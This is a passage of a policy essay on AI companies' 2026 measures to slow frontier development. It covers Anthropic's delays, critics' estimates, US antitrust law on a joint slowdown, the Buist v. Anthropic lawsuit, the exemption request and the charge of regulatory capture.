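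The delay may do little for safety, and may cost little, because Anthropic did not stop its research. The model it starts in January can presumably include whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. His estimate covers only the speed of progress. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft of its weights much harder, the delay will have done more for safety than his estimate implies.

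Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause was therefore tied to progress on safety and security, with no set end date. The company had held models back before. In April it announced Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, but did not release it. In the summer it was giving a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners. The pause is the simplest of Anthropic's measures to check, because outsiders can see whether a model is on sale. But a release pause doesn't stop Anthropic's own researchers from using the model.

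The third measure deals with that problem, but only briefly. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. It is the closest of the 2026 measures to the 1974 moratorium because it defines which work has to wait and for how long. During the two weeks, Anthropic can still use the model for safety research, and it can use older models for anything. Anthropic also appears to decide for itself which models advance the frontier.

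Amodei recommended that the law set a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted the gap as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. The race models also suggest that a company acting alone would choose a shorter wait.

Lifland thought the 14-day wait would be more useful than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of its research. He estimated that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By his estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stressed that these estimates were very uncertain and that the longer wait would matter only if it applied to every small improvement in a model. He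 would prefer a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, and an immediate pause while the United States tries to negotiate with China.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to a man driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

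METR's staff inside Anthropic should be able to see whether the company keeps to the 14 days and whether pretraining waits until January. Amodei announced both measures only at the end of November, so it is too early to know whether Anthropic will keep to them under competition. Anthropic made its decision while OpenAI's newer models were already on sale, which is mildly encouraging. It will face a harder choice in January if its security is still not good enough and a rival has just released a better model.

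## Antitrust law and the suspicion of self-interest

The biologists who signed the Berg letter had no reason to worry about antitrust law when they agreed to postpone experiments. They were not selling anything, so the delay took no product away from customers and raised no price. If the leading AI companies made each other the same promise, they would be competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and could make that agreement illegal, even if every company sincerely feared a disaster. The obstacle arises because the companies sell competing products, however much money is involved, so two small firms would face it as much as Google and OpenAI do.

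### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate parties made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition. A company that acts alone falls outside section 1. Anthropic could therefore delay pretraining its next model in November 2026 without risk under this section, as long as it made the decision by itself.

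Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the court will not hear a defence that the agreement did some good. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, usually by showing that the companies control much of the market. The companies can answer that the agreement also helped competition, for example by creating a product that customers trust more. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. The choice of test matters a great deal because plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason.

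A joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output. If AI companies all agreed to improve their models more slowly, subscribers would pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them, much as drivers would pay more for the same petrol if oil companies all agreed to pump less. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting to a conspiracy. The car makers had allegedly held back a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would say they were making time for one, but both cases involve competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate.

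A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". AI companies could still argue that a shared safety test makes their products better, because that is an argument about how they compete. They would have much more trouble arguing that competition itself has become too dangerous, which is close to what Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026.

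The conditions that would help a slowdown last also make it look like a cartel. In the payoff example, two companies earn more by pausing together than by racing, and each is tempted to cheat, but fear of retaliation deters them. Economists explain price-fixing cartels the same way. Antitrust enforcers are especially wary of markets with a few sellers who can watch each other closely.

### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

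Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI had already run into this problem in 2023. Their paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would study the danger, take precautions, and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds. Unlike Amodei's proposal to slow down the whole field, this scheme would leave companies free to race until a model failed a test.

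Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. They thought it was promising, but named antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. The last column of the table shows how the legal rules above apply to each version.

| Version | Why the other developers pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each company really decides for itself |
| Collective agreement | They have promised each other to do so | High |
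| Shared auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails one auditor's tests | High, because the auditor does not change what the rivals have agreed |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Very low, because the government imposes the pause |

Part of the third version already existed by the end of 2026, since METR had staff or an access agreement at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has announced that it would pause if METR found a danger in the other's models. Such a promise would make the evaluators far more useful for a joint pause, but it would also make the arrangement much harder to defend in court.

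### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and that they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They seek a jury trial, a court order against the alleged agreement, and three times their losses, the standard award in a private antitrust case.

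The plaintiffs say that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. They argue that consumers are harmed when the chief rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". According to Huamani and Chan, Sam Altman had written in very similar words that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs.

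According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements. The complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation came on 15 September, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

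The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue from the first statement that the companies knew they were coordinating, and from the second that they went ahead anyway. A jury could just as easily think that a company asking for permission was trying to obey the law.

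Proving an agreement will be difficult. Competitors may reach the same decision independently, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give some reason to think they did not. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary its publisher credits to the AI model ChatGPT-5.6, concludes that the complaint probably meets this standard. It cites an alleged working group of the companies since July and OpenAI's earlier approach to members of Congress about whether a joint slowdown would be legal. It also notes that the group may have discussed only testing and security, and that praising a rival's essay is not a promise to follow it. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because public evidence ties it less closely to the private talks than it ties the other three companies.

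The plaintiffs will find it even harder to show a loss. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, and the companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber. They may have a better chance of getting a court order against a future slowdown than compensation for a past one.

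The companies' best defence is to tell the court that their leaders' statements in September committed them to nothing. This would be embarrassing, because the public had taken those statements as a rare promise to put safety first.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and the law would probably protect such requests. In a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against the trucking industry, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together for laws that benefit them. AI companies can therefore jointly ask the government to slow them all down, but they take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down.

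Courts usually take months to decide whether a case like this can go ahead, so in early December 2026 it was probably still in its opening stage. Even so, a cautious lawyer at any of the four companies would already advise executives to say less to their rivals about pace, in public or in private, because the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about training schedules and safety if the judge lets the case proceed, and their proposed class may include millions of people.

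### The request for an exemption

Amodei had made a fairly modest request, writing that the government could mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A waiver for conversations would let engineers compare dangerous test results, but a promise to train more slowly would still be open to antitrust challenge.

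An agency's waiver would also leave the companies exposed to private suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, can promise not to sue, but subscribers could still do so. Only an act of Congress, or a scheme that Congress has already authorised, can block private suits.

The first official response was hostile. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that on 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic, and said that this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set policy on AI. But the Trump administration later called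 the exemption bid "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and frequent critic of big technology companies, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Trump's objection contradicts Ferguson's. Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that, if strong, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Ferguson thinks regulation would protect the companies from challengers. A rule might do one or the other, depending on whom it covers and how much it costs them, but it is unlikely to do both.

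Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of them whether the law should treat an agreement to slow AI for safety as ordinary cooperation. The answers, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), are anonymous, and the Chamber does not say how many people replied. The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that the agencies should issue guidance. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned against letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise and might then have to weigh many other social and economic aims too. A third preferred direct regulation of frontier AI, arguing that the developers had shown that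 their own incentives would not keep the public safe.

### Legal routes that already exist

Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He identifies several existing routes, which offer different levels of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are much more hostile to the companies and call the exemption request a ruse, but they too think safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

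The simplest route is for companies to ask the government first. The Justice Department will tell them in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In April 2020 the Department used such a letter to clear several medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment together. The letters do not bind private plaintiffs or judges, but a court might take one as a sign that the plan was reasonable.

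Companies can also write safety standards through an independent standards body, as many industries do. A standard for how to test a model carries less antitrust risk than a limit on how quickly models may improve. A federal law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint projects under the rule of reason and protects partners from triple damages if they register. However, it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the research each partner does outside the project, as a slowdown would.

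The strongest protection comes from the Defense Production Act. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Act might cover a real slowdown if the government accepted that AI safety was a matter of national defence, but this would need the support of an administration that has dismissed the exemption request.

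The biotechnology companies of the late 1970s inadvertently avoided the antitrust problem. Genentech and Lilly each sent their own plans to NIH and waited for its answer, without having to promise each other anything. AI companies could do the same if a government agency set a pace and each company separately agreed to keep to it. The White House accord of September 2026 is a small step toward this, though it sets no pace. Such an arrangement could still amount to a conspiracy if the companies privately settled the terms before the agency announced them.

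### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. After the September essay, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained more specifically that a handful of powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology could advance. He said its rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with these companies and so has a commercial interest too, but his objection would still apply if their motives were completely sincere.

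In October, the writer Scott Alexander published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a reply to critics' theories that the companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, that they want to distract people from more immediate harms, and that they want rules under which only a few big firms can be trusted with AI.

His first argument is that independent experts are equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar case study. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72 per cent wanted safety research given higher priority. He also lists people who gave up a great deal to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although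 refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei joined a long strategy debate with other people worried about superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could be brought to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would raise more money and win.

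The history is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says, since he was proposing cooperation nine years before his company sold shares to the public. It is weaker evidence about the companies as a whole. Hedley recalls that a colleague responded to the idea of a coalition by asking how it would help to beat competitors, and Alexander adds that the business side usually won such arguments. If a slowdown has become easier to discuss in 2026, it may be because people like Brockman now see some advantage in it.

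Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that a product might kill everyone invites governments to restrict it, and a company that only wanted to keep out small competitors could have chosen a safer message. The argument gained some support in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order over safety fears led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide.

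None of this fully answers Gomez or Ferguson, because sincere people can still write rules that suit themselves. The economist Bruce Yandle described the pattern in 1983 using bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans were good for business. The bootleggers' support did not make the Baptists insincere, but it does give outsiders a reason to check who wrote the details of a law.

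### Whether a slowdown would pay

The critics' suspicion makes sense only if a joint slowdown would be profitable, and judging by the companies' accounts, it could be. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on developing future models. If all the companies cut such spending together, they would save money without losing customers to a better model, and prices would probably fall more slowly.

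Whether the savings would exceed the lost growth depends on how fast the business is growing. By the rough calculation used earlier, OpenAI could make up for a three-month standstill by cutting costs if its revenue would otherwise have grown by half, though long compute contracts might prevent those cuts. If revenue would otherwise have tripled, no realistic saving would be enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much closer to the second rate, so a standstill would probably have reduced their profits. As the industry matures and growth slows, a joint slowdown will look more attractive to companies and deserve more suspicion.

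Companies outside the agreement would also limit the profits. A voluntary slowdown among four American firms would give Meta, Cohere and the Chinese developers time to catch up. To profit for long, the four would need a law that restrained their competitors too. Ferguson objected to combining new regulation with an exemption for this reason, and the objection is reasonable.

The burden on small companies depends on the form of the rules. The cost of monitoring like OpenAI's rises with the amount of computing it covers, so a small company would pay in proportion to its size. Hosting a team of outside evaluators costs roughly the same for any company, so it burdens a small one more. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies both costs, but it would still make it harder for one of them to reach the frontier.

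If a joint slowdown did raise profits, the large sums in AI would help to bring it about, so it is inconsistent to believe both that the slowdown is a scheme to make money and that commercial motives make it impossible. But companies moved by profit would choose the parts of a slowdown that save money, such as smaller training runs and fewer new models, and neglect the parts that cost money, such as monitoring and security. So far the companies have mostly done the reverse. OpenAI added monitoring, and Anthropic moved engineers to security. Anthropic also greatly increased its commitments to buy compute, which a cartel trying to restrict output would not normally do.
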